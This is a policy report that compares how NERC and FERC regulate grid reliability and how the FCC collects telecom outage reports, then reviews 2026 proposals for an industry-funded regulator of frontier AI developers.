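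NERC and FERC had known about the problem for a decade. A cold spell in February 2011 disabled power plants in Texas and led to rolling blackouts. After investigating, staff from the two bodies recommended that August that plant owners protect their equipment against freezing. NERC later issued guidance on winter preparation. Owners could ignore both without penalty. A 2021 Texas Tribune investigation cited by Macey and colleagues found that Texas grid operators had also disregarded NERC's recommendations after another cold snap in 2014.

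FERC could have ordered NERC to write a winterization standard at any time in those ten years, and it did not.

The first binding rule was a modest one that required generator owners to prepare written cold-weather plans. NERC began work on it after a cold spell in January 2018, FERC approved it in August 2021, and it took effect in April 2023. Before it took effect, Winter Storm Elliott knocked out 90,500 megawatts across the eastern grid in December 2022, and operators in the Southeast cut off 5,400 megawatts of demand. Energy Central reports that about 80 percent of failures happened at temperatures above the plants' documented limits, so a plant's stated cold rating was evidently a poor guide to its performance.

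A stricter standard, EOP-012, required owners to install freeze protection, and NERC had to write it three times:

- FERC approved the first version in February 2023, but found that it did not say clearly which plants it covered and left the deadlines for repairs open-ended.
- A second version took effect in October 2024, and FERC again ordered NERC to tighten its rules on corrective action.
- FERC approved the third version on September 18, 2025, and it took effect on October 1, more than four and a half years after the Texas outages.

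The third version applies to 1,314 generator owners. They have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new protection. If the 48 months run from October 2025, some plants may not have the new equipment until October 2029. The third version also removes ambiguous language about cost from its definition of the constraints that can excuse a plant from freeze protection, and the enforcement body must check each claimed constraint.

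Texas moved faster under its own rule. By October 2025 the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had carried out 4,079 inspections of power plants and transmission sites over four winters and three summers, so inspections must have begun in the first winter after the 2021 disaster. Outages at plants other than wind and solar exceeded 30,000 megawatts in 2021 but stayed between about 8,000 and 10,000 in three later storms. The storms differed in severity, so these figures do not isolate the rule's effect, but such a large and consistent fall suggests the inspections helped. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records no energy emergency in Texas and no systemwide outages during the 2026 storm.

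NERC still cannot regulate part of the hazard. Power Magazine notes that freeze protection for gas wells and pipelines is voluntary in most of North America. NERC has worked around this by regulating the electrical side. A standard that FERC approved in February 2024 requires operators to prioritize keeping power on at critical gas facilities when they cut it elsewhere, because shutting off a pipeline's compressors can leave gas plants without fuel.

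### Why the substation standard was faster

On April 16, 2013, attackers fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout. On March 7, 2014, FERC ordered NERC to submit a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC filed the standard, CIP-014, on May 23. FERC approved it that November, and it took effect in October 2015.

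The 90-day deadline covered only one stage of a process that took two and a half years. Nearly eleven months passed between the attack and FERC's order, and just over sixteen between NERC's filing and the date the standard took effect. The cold-weather rules took even longer.

Much of the difference comes from the order, which required NERC to address the subject by a deadline. FERC set no deadline for a binding rule after the 2011 freeze.

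The two standards also required very different things. CIP-014 requires the owners of important substations to identify which sites could destabilize the grid if attackers disabled them, and an outside reviewer checks that assessment. The owners must then evaluate the threats to those sites and write a security plan, which also gets an outside review. The standard does not specify wall heights or which sites need armed guards, so engineers could agree on the process without first agreeing on the right defences.

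A winterization standard is harder to write because someone must decide how cold it could get at each plant, which components would freeze, how long repairs may take and when a repair is too expensive to require. The current standard sets the design temperature at the level that only 0.2 percent of hourly winter readings since 2000 fall below. This is a minimum requirement, and during Winter Storm Elliott, temperatures in Knoxville, Tennessee, fell below the local threshold for about five hours and later for another 20.

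Cost recovery probably mattered as well. CIP-014 applied mostly to transmission companies, which can usually recover their costs through regulated rates. Many of the power plant owners who would have had to buy insulation and heating cables had no such guarantee.

A rule for frontier developers modelled on CIP-014 could be adopted fairly quickly. It might require each company to identify its most dangerous capabilities, write a plan for them and have an outsider review both. An auditor could confirm that the company had taken these steps, but the rule would not set a required level of safety, so the quality of the protection would depend on the reviewer.

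### Critics and defenders

In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, Macey, Welton and Wiseman accept that NERC did "an admirable job" for decades, but argue that its structure suits an industry that no longer exists. When regulated monopolies ran nearly everything, regulators knew whom to blame for a blackout. Competition has made blame harder to assign. They also argue that the existing companies' influence over the rules makes NERC favour the large conventional plants those companies understand.

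The record supports much of this. Responsibility for the 2021 Texas blackout was blurred. When the head of the state's utility commission resigned afterward, she wrote that the gas companies, their state regulator, the generators, the local utilities, ERCOT and the Legislature shared the blame. She had an obvious interest in spreading it, but no single body had authority over the whole chain from gas well to household.

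Recent winters also give reason to doubt that conventional plants are the dependable part of the system. According to Energy Central, gas plants made up about 70 percent of the outages in the mid-Atlantic grid during Winter Storm Elliott. Coal was the main cause of the rise in plant failures in 2025.

The charge of bias towards conventional plants is harder to settle. In 2024 Macey, Welton and Wiseman wrote that NERC paid too little attention to batteries, small local grids and stronger links between regions. NERC now credits batteries with helping to steady the grid's frequency, but warns that they cannot carry it through a long winter storm. It also reports that transfers between regions help in a crisis. In January 2024, the Northwest imported an average of 4,900 megawatts over five days of extreme cold. NERC may study such links, but Congress barred it from ordering anyone to build them.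 The industry body's apparent lack of interest is therefore partly due to the statute.

Macey, Welton and Wiseman want more direct government oversight. One obvious change would be to let FERC correct a standard itself instead of sending it back. The cold-weather rules show how long the present arrangement can take. FERC identified serious gaps in February 2023 and did not have a version it considered adequate until September 2025. But the ten years of inaction before 2021 did more damage, and a power to rewrite standards would not have helped then, because FERC already had the power to demand a standard and did not use it.

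First and Faugust, two FERC lawyers, give the more favourable account in a 2025 article in the Energy Bar Association's journal. They judge the system mainly by its ability to change. They say that over twenty years NERC and FERC moved from rigid rules to a closer focus on risk, while FERC kept its supervisory role. Their best example is enforcement. In the early years, they write, "every violation demanded a novel", meaning even a trivial breach required a long written case. The compliance exception now spares staff much of that work in minor cases. They also describe how the rules came to cover extreme weather and solar, wind and battery plants.

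First and Faugust's account is persuasive evidence that an industry body can reform itself, but weaker evidence about blackouts. A regulator can improve its procedures for years while a known hazard goes unregulated, as happened with winterization. First and Faugust themselves say that future changes to the system should have to show concrete reliability benefits. The two accounts are closer by that test than they first appear, because both depend on whether NERC can respond to a new danger before it causes a disaster.

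### Data centers as a test of speed

NERC faces such a danger from data centers. Many switch automatically to backup batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips. If a fault on one line lowers the voltage across a wide area, many sites can disconnect within seconds. The grid then has more generation than demand, and its frequency and voltage rise.

In July 2024, a line fault in the eastern grid caused data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. In February 2025, another fault led to a drop of 1,800 megawatts, Utility Dive reports. The second drop was about three times the output of Eastlake 5, the generator whose shutdown contributed to the 2003 blackout. The American Public Power Association counts two drops of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more above 100 megawatts. None of these events caused a cascade, but NERC (2026) acknowledged that planners'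 studies did not predict the losses.

NERC's first formal response was a Level 2 alert, sent to utilities in September 2025, that recommended actions. The replies showed that companies "generally did not have sufficient processes" or procedures for the risk, according to the follow-up alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026).

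NERC issued that follow-up on May 4, 2026, at Level 3, the most urgent grade. It was only the third such alert in the organization's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They include collecting better data on how data centers behave and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), checking at least once a year how much disturbance the affected areas could withstand.

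NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies "must implement" the alert's seven actions. But Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026) points out that the actions are not reliability standards and that nobody can be fined for ignoring them. Recipients had to acknowledge the alert within a week and answer 33 questions by August. Their answers show NERC which companies are unprepared, information it lacked after the 2011 freeze.

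The alert also went only to companies already on NERC's register, which included transmission owners and grid operators but not the data centers themselves. To reach the data centers, NERC pursued three measures at once, set out in its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026): the alert, a new category of registered company and a set of binding standards.

Much of the work is deciding which sites belong in the new category. In spring 2026 NERC proposed to register sites with a connected load of at least 20 megawatts and a grid connection of 60 kilovolts or more. The standards that passed their final ballot in October cover only sites with at least 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, so they exclude a 30-megawatt site that the spring proposal would have registered. There may be sound engineering reasons for a higher threshold, but data centers are often close together, and one line fault could disconnect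 several smaller sites at once.

The standards that NERC filed in November bind nobody until FERC approves them. NERC's speed up to the filing compares with the earlier cases as follows:

| Hazard | Early warning | FERC's order for a standard | NERC's filing | Warning to filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on substations | April 2013 | March 2014 | May 2014 | 13 months |
| Freezing power plants | February 2011 | None before the 2021 outages | October 2022, for the first freeze-protection standard | 11 years and 8 months |
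| Sudden loss of data-center demand | July 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 28 months |

Drafting under a deadline took 77 days for substations and about four months for data centers. In both cases, most of the delay came before FERC issued its order. NERC used that time to study data centers, but large sites kept connecting to the grid with no reliability standard of their own. A faster ballot would shorten only the final stage. FERC could save more time by ordering a standard when the first serious near miss becomes known, though the drafters would then have less evidence.

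## How does telecom outage reporting work?

A regulator can respond early to a new danger only if it hears about the first failures. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore bases much of its oversight of telephone networks on outage reports. Carriers must report large outages, usually within hours, and the FCC uses the reports to learn why networks fail. Unlike FERC, it mostly lets companies decide how reliable their equipment should be.

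The attacks of September 11, 2001 damaged telephone lines and disrupted mobile service in Lower Manhattan. In response, the FCC created the current system, the Network Outage Reporting System (NORS), in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*. Wireline and cable companies already had to report outages. That year the FCC extended the requirement to wireless and satellite companies and set a common measure of an outage's size for all four.

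### Which outages count

The rules form Part 4 of Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, current on August 5, 2026, they cover companies that provide telephone service by wire, cable, mobile network, satellite or internet. They also cover undersea cables and the signaling networks that set up calls. Resellers, which sell service over another company's network, must report too. The network's owner often cannot see which of a reseller's customers have lost service.

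An outage is a "significant degradation" in users' ability to establish and maintain a connection, caused by a failure or poor performance of the provider's network. A provider may have to report an outage even if its network still carries some calls. Under the general threshold, it must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. User-minutes are the length of the outage in minutes multiplied by the number of users it could affect.

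Under the general threshold, a carrier must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and totals at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of people affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. An outage affecting 25,000 people becomes reportable after 36 minutes, and one affecting 1,000 people after 15 hours. An outage that affects ten million people for 29 minutes totals 290 million user-minutes but is not reportable under this threshold because it is a minute too short.

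The count includes people who never tried to make a call during the outage. Because mobile users move around, a wireless carrier has to estimate how many a failed switch served. It multiplies the number of large cell sites that went down by its average number of users per site. A carrier with 50 million users and 50,000 sites would count 1,000 users for each site that went down, whether it was in a city centre or a rural area. This makes the figure easy to calculate and check, but somewhat less accurate.

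Companies must report some outages no matter how few users they affect. A wireless carrier must report the loss of a mobile switching center, which connects calls for a whole area, if it lasts at least 30 minutes. Wireline and cable companies must report outages of at least 30 minutes that could affect major military bases, nuclear power plants or large airports.

Another reporting threshold, for lost circuits, shows how such a measure can go out of date. It originally counted DS3 circuits, once the standard for carrying large amounts of traffic. Carriers then moved that traffic to much larger fiber links, and filings about minor disruptions rose markedly over ten years. The FCC (2016) called the old threshold "obsolete and unhelpful" and replaced it with one based on fiber capacity.

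### Emergency calls and deadlines

Part 4 has separate triggers for the 911 emergency number and the 988 suicide and crisis line. Most use the same thresholds of 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, for problems such as a 911 call center losing its connection or callers' locations not appearing on its screens. But if one of the special routers that direct 911 calls stops processing them for 30 minutes, the carrier must report the failure regardless of how many people it affects.

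The carrier must also warn the affected call center directly, by telephone and in writing unless they have agreed on another method. The warning must include whatever the carrier knows about the cause, the area affected and when service should return. The first update is due within two hours. After a large AT&T 911 failure in March 2017, the FCC noted that call centers play a critical role in telling the public when 911 stops working, which they can do only if they know about the failure.

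All the deadlines below run from the moment the company discovers the outage.

| Filing | Wireline, cable, mobile and satellite telephone | Internet-based voice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to an affected 911 or 988 center | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Notification to the FCC | 120 minutes | 240 minutes if the outage could affect 911 or 988; otherwise 24 hours |
| Initial report | 72 hours | None |
| Final report | 30 days | 30 days |

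The notification is a brief filing that gives the name of the reporting company, when the problem began, what seems to be wrong, where it is, and whom to contact. The initial report contains everything the company knows by then. A company can withdraw the notification or the initial report if it filed by mistake, so it has little reason to wait until it is certain. The final report must be complete, and someone with authority to legally bind the company must swear that it is true.

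Starting the clock at discovery is fair to a company that could not have known sooner, but it also gives more time to a company that monitors its network badly. In 2003, FirstEnergy's grid operators went more than an hour without noticing that their alarms had stopped. Under a rule like Part 4, the clock would not have started during that time.

### Internet-based voice and broadband

The FCC extended its outage reporting rules to internet-based telephone service, or VoIP, in 2012, after a series of serious outages that nobody had been required to report. VoIP companies already had a legal duty to provide 911 service, but without reports the FCC could not tell whether they were meeting that duty. The rules cover "interconnected" services, which can exchange calls with ordinary telephone numbers.

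VoIP companies file one fewer document than traditional telephone companies and have more time to report. Their general threshold is also higher, because an outage of 900,000 user-minutes counts only if customers lose service completely. If calls connect but the sound is too poor to understand, a traditional telephone company might have to report the problem and a VoIP company might not.

Broadband is the largest gap in outage reporting. When Verizon's internet service failed in the Northeast in January 2021, the FCC had to gather the facts itself because, as its *Incident Report* (2021) explained, providers were not required to report internet outages. Part 4 still has no threshold based on the number of broadband customers who lose service. A broadband failure can lead to a report if it also takes down telephone service or enough large circuits, but the loss of internet access alone does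 not count.

### What the FCC does with the reports

FCC staff look for patterns in the reports and sometimes investigate a single outage. An advisory committee, the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council, recommends best practices, such as testing a change in a laboratory before making it on a live network. In 2004 the FCC called the intended result a "data-driven, self-improvement model," in which companies would learn from one another's failures without the government having to tell them how to run their networks.

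The FCC presumes outage reports are confidential. Since 2021 it has allowed state, federal, tribal and territorial agencies to read reports about their own jurisdictions if they certify that they need the information and can protect it. An agency may share details with outsiders only when a specific emergency is under way or imminent, and the recipients must destroy their copies afterwards. The FCC (2025) has proposed removing some barriers to state access.

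Agencies may publish totals only if the totals combine data from at least four companies and nobody could identify any of the companies. In a state with three mobile carriers, an agency therefore could not publish figures for mobile service alone.

### Disaster reporting

A hurricane can cause so many failures that reporting each one separately would take engineers away from repairs. The FCC therefore runs a second system, the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS). When the FCC activates DIRS for an area, companies report daily which equipment is working and how many customers lack service. DIRS began as a voluntary system in 2007, following recommendations from a panel on Hurricane Katrina, and became mandatory for most telephone companies in February 2025.

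A company that reports an outage through DIRS on time generally does not have to file ordinary reports on it. In September 2025 the FCC (2025) clarified the scope of this exemption. In May 2026 the FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2026) replaced ten worksheets with one form and let companies confirm with a single click that nothing had changed since the previous day. The order also made it voluntary for most companies to report how many broadband users had lost service.

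The most disputed change eliminated the final DIRS report, which companies had filed within 24 hours of the system's deactivation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued that these reports kept companies accountable and left a definitive record. The FCC replied that companies often could not yet know when service would return, and that wrong estimates sent repair crews and supplies to the wrong places. This is a good reason not to rely on the reports during an emergency, but a weaker reason not to require an account afterward. Since DIRS also suspends ordinary outage reports, a company may never have to file a sworn explanation of why its network failed in a storm.

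According to TLP's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026), the final reports ended on June 30, 2026. Resellers became exempt from DIRS the same day but must still file ordinary outage reports.

The order also covers networks for police, firefighters and other first responders, including FirstNet, the national network that AT&T operates. AT&T and Verizon objected that this would duplicate existing reports. The FCC answered that no operator had ever volunteered separate information on these networks. If a public safety network's status matches that of a company's ordinary network, the company can simply say so. The duty begins on November 30, 2026, or later if the system is not ready, according to Mondaq's *FCC Modernizes DIRS Reporting and Narrows Obligations for Non-Facilities-Based Providers*.

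One set of disaster rules requires more than reporting. Mobile carriers that run their own networks must let customers of a rival hit by a disaster roam on those networks when technically feasible, arrange to lend one another equipment, and test their roaming arrangements every year.

### The AT&T outage of February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on February 22, 2024, an AT&T Mobility employee added a piece of equipment to the company's live network during routine overnight maintenance. Another employee had configured it incorrectly. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review such work, but nobody had. Equipment further down the network lacked the controls to contain the error and passed it on. The network then went into "protect mode", an automatic shutdown meant to stop faults from spreading, and at 2:45 it disconnected every device on it nationwide.

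The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) lists more than 125 million disconnected devices, 92 million blocked voice calls and 25,000 prevented calls to 911. With that many devices disconnected, the outage passed the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes in less than half a second, but it did not become reportable until it had lasted half an hour.

AT&T took almost two hours to undo the change. Then millions of phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some calls, including calls to 911, kept failing after that. AT&T had prepared its network to shut down safely but not to restart under that load.

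Phones that lose their normal service can usually still call 911 in "SOS mode" through any available network. This worked for AT&T customers whose phones connected to another carrier's towers, but not for those whose phones connected to AT&T's, because those towers had no voice service.

FirstNet lost service too. AT&T restored FirstNet's equipment first, by 5:00 a.m., but did not begin notifying FirstNet customers until 5:53, more than three hours after the failure began. The outage posed a significant risk to first responders' readiness, according to the Commerce Department OIG's *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024). The new duty to report on FirstNet applies only when the FCC has activated DIRS, normally for a disaster, so it would not cover a repeat of this outage.

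Within 48 hours AT&T had searched its network for other equipment that lacked the same controls and had installed the controls there. It later changed its procedures so that maintenance could not start until someone had confirmed that the required reviews were complete. The FCC's public safety staff published their findings five months after the outage and referred the case to the agency's Enforcement Bureau for possible violations of the reporting and 911 rules. The bureau's investigation was still open in August 2024, according to The Star's *AT&T to pay $950,000 to resolve investigation into 911 outage* (2024).

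The settlement in The Star's headline concerned a different, much smaller failure. In August 2023 an AT&T contractor accidentally disabled part of AT&T's network during a test, and more than 400 calls to 911 failed over 74 minutes. The FCC investigated whether AT&T failed to deliver the calls and to warn the call centers in time. Besides paying the penalty, AT&T agreed to a three-year compliance plan.

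### Reporting without a required level of reliability

In November 2024 FCC staff concluded that AT&T could probably have prevented or limited the February outage by following the advisory council's best practices. The relevant practices, all about ten years old or older, included testing changes in realistic conditions, checking complicated configurations before and after installing them, and having a plan to reverse a change that went wrong. The FCC listed these practices in a notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement…* (2024), but only urged companies to adopt them.

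FCC staff had reached much the same conclusion about AT&T's 2017 outage, in which about 12,600 people tried and failed to reach 911 through the usual network. AT&T thus had two large failures, seven years apart, that known precautions would probably have prevented or reduced. The reports made both failures visible and let staff identify the causes, but AT&T remained free to decide which precautions to take.

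NERC can penalize an electric utility for letting a branch grow too close to a major line, even if the power never fails. The FCC has no equivalent rule against a telephone company skipping a peer review. It can penalize late reports and failures to deliver emergency calls, although carriers have challenged in court its power to impose fines. Part 4 sets no limit on the number of outages and no deadline for restoring service, so a company could have a reportable outage every month and still comply fully by filing each report on time.

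Reporting still has some effect on behaviour. Executives know that a large outage will bring questions from the FCC, and AT&T made its first corrections within two days of its outage. But the corrections came after the harm, and FCC staff could only encourage other carriers to make them too. Power plant owners could also ignore the advice issued after the 2011 freeze.

### Should outage reports be public?

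Carriers argue that outage reports should be confidential, first for security reasons. A detailed report can show which equipment failed, where it is and why the fault spread, and an attacker could use that information. Competitors could also quote a company's reports in their advertising. Engineers may also write more frankly if customers and their lawyers will not read the reports. This last argument is limited because a company already swears to its final report, and the FCC can use that report in an investigation that leads to a penalty.

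One argument for publication is that companies tell their customers little about outages. At 7:05 a.m. on the day of the 2024 outage, AT&T announced that "some of our customers" were having interruptions. This may have been true, since many phones had reconnected by then, but it did not indicate that the whole network had gone down. Three weeks later, AT&T had still not given a definitive starting time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024). The FCC's report in July gave the starting time to the minute.

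On January 14, 2026, Verizon's mobile service failed for at least ten hours. Verizon blamed a software issue and offered affected customers a $20 credit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'*. Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Letter to Verizon* (2026) complained that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause to the public. Under Part 4, Verizon's sworn final report was due in mid-February, but customers had no right to see it.

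In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information on Effects of January 2026 Verizon Outage* (2026), the FCC also asked the public how the outage had affected them. Carriers can count blocked calls but usually cannot tell which ones delayed an ambulance. Publishing the basic facts of an outage sooner would help hospitals, local governments and customers match their own records to it.

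A regulator can publish an account of an outage without releasing the raw filings. The FCC's account of the AT&T outage described the missing review, the poor testing and the overloaded registration systems without saying where the equipment was or how to attack it. The security argument is therefore a better reason to edit and delay publication than to keep reports secret permanently. The FCC currently decides case by case whether to publish such an account. Combined statistics would be a poor substitute in an industry with as few companies as frontier AI, because readers could easily guess whose failures the figures described.

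## Who has proposed a body like this for frontier AI, and with what powers?

By early December 2026, Congress had not given anyone the kind of authority over frontier developers that NERC has over the grid. States were writing their own rules in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Proposals for a national regime have multiplied since 2024. They differ mainly on whether a government office should write the rules or, as on the grid, a body that the industry runs and pays for.

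### From NERC to FINRA

Christopher Covino, a cybersecurity policy adviser, proposed copying the grid's oversight model in a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Under his plan, Congress would let an industry body write and enforce safety rules for AI developers, and a government agency would approve the rules and ask for new ones. Covino suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could grow into that body, and that the developers' existing voluntary commitments could become its first standards.

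Covino's reasons were partly political. California's SB-1047 originally proposed a state division to write and enforce standards for developers, but legislators changed the bill drastically after the industry objected. Covino thought a federal version had no chance. But a bill to create a non-government regulator for water utilities' cybersecurity had Republican sponsors and industry support.

Covino's proposal kept nearly all of NERC's structure, including a technically competent overseer, which he said Congress would have to create or designate. He left fines, funding and any power over new models to others. He also acknowledged that the grid's self-regulation had evolved over decades. This weakens the comparison, because utilities had been writing operating guides for more than forty years when Congress made NERC's standards binding, while AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum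 only in 2023.

Most later proposals refer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is the same general type of SRO as NERC. Brokerages must join it to trade securities, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

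The main difference is that FERC cannot rewrite a standard that NERC submits. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises, as Thomas notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). With that power, FERC could have corrected the freeze-protection standard itself. FINRA can also make minor rule changes faster than NERC, because they take effect on publication and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

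### A detailed design for an AI regulator

Mark Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate, has worked out the FINRA idea in more detail than the companies have. The supervisor in his proposal could demand a rule by a deadline, as FERC can, and impose its own if the industry body failed to respond adequately. He expects developers would otherwise write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The threat of an imposed rule should help, but only if the supervisor is more willing to use its powers than FERC was on winterization before 2021.

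Membership would be compulsory for any American organization maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training). Only a handful of models on the market exceed that number. Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the members, adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability, because members could set the boundary to suit themselves.

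In April 2026 he proposed a board seat for every member company. By July he preferred that the members elect a smaller number of industry governors, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones. New independent governors would need majority support from both groups on the board. The supervisor could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a sitting member, so a new president could not simply replace the board.

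The body's staff would examine how companies train and monitor their models. Every covered model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's employees would use it. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court, much as a utility can appeal a NERC penalty to FERC and then to court.

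Thomas's funding plan is also close to NERC's. The body would charge companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. He also borrows NERC's idea of a committee of technical experts. Safety officers from each developer would sit on it and report new risks to the board.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency most of these advantages, including high salaries and industry funding, but argues that it never has. He estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much.

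### Google's proposal and Hassabis's

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and named both NERC and FINRA among its models. The industry would fund the FARO, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Its board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions Google doesn't specify.

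Google would also start with the threshold of 10^26 operations, which it considers a crude measure of risk. The FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology would then replace the threshold with a test of what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor to check annually whether it had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. The company would have a chance to address the auditor's findings before the final report went to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common standards would come later.

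Google's plan keeps NERC's industry funding, federal supervision and compulsory membership, but it proposes no fine for a false attestation and leaves open whether the FARO could hold back a model whose developer had failed an audit. The FARO's audits might therefore carry no consequences, like NERC's in 2003.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more specific about releases in an essay the following month, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He describes a standards body that would test models with the help of federal agencies and the national laboratories. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would probably provide most of its money. A model would count as frontier if it passed certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks, wherever its developer was based.

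Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if it thought one necessary. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he would like it to start "before year-end".

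A compulsory test before release would go beyond anything NERC does. NERC mostly checks whether companies follow its standards while they operate, and it does not require utilities to pass an examination before switching on each new power plant. Aviation is a closer precedent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the day it opened.

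### The plan at the White House

By July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator, similar to FINRA, that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

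The plan was partly a response to complaints about the government's improvised interventions. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it had found. With a permanent body, developers would at least know the procedure in advance.

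Much of the design was still unsettled, including the tests, the funding and the SEC's role. Thomas objects that the SEC knows how to supervise SROs but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A supervisor can acquire some technical expertise, as FERC did when it set up its reliability office. But FERC already knew the electricity industry, while the SEC would have to learn about AI from the beginning.

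### The industry body without a supervisor

The leading companies had wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

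Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out its enforcement powers. There was no confirmed launch by early December.

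The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, but without a statute the body would be more like NERC before 2007, which had only peer pressure to enforce its rules. A developer could refuse to join, or leave when a rule became expensive. With only a few members, one departure could matter a great deal.

The lack of a statute could also limit what members can legally agree on. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception so that rival developers can coordinate on safety. He thinks the president could exempt a voluntary body sooner by sponsoring it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilizing industry for national defense. A body set up without the government would not have that protection. Without an exception, an agreement to use a common test is probably fairly easy to defend, but an agreement among three of the largest developers to delay their next models would be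 much riskier.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Days later Trump chose four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the force has no statutory authority. The accord includes some outside checking, as NERC's system does, but it has no compulsory membership, no common rulebook and no supervisor that can punish a company for breaking its promise.

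### Plans that rely on a government office

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) argues for a stronger public role and proposes building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it and let it hire outside the usual civil service limits. Once CAISI had enough staff and computing power, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release.

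Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal would also require annual audits and periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified outsiders.

This arrangement resembles telecom regulation more than grid regulation, because the government learns about the risk and the company decides what to do about it. But OpenAI would publish the findings, while the FCC keeps outage reports confidential. Customers and investors could therefore put pressure on a developer that ignored a serious warning. The plan depends heavily on CAISI, a small agency with unsettled leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI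 safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). If CAISI missed deadlines because it was short of staff, models would go through unevaluated.

OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Three months later it was helping to plan a body without government oversight. The two positions are compatible if the private body would operate only until Congress acts, but its members may become less eager for a statute once they have their own body.

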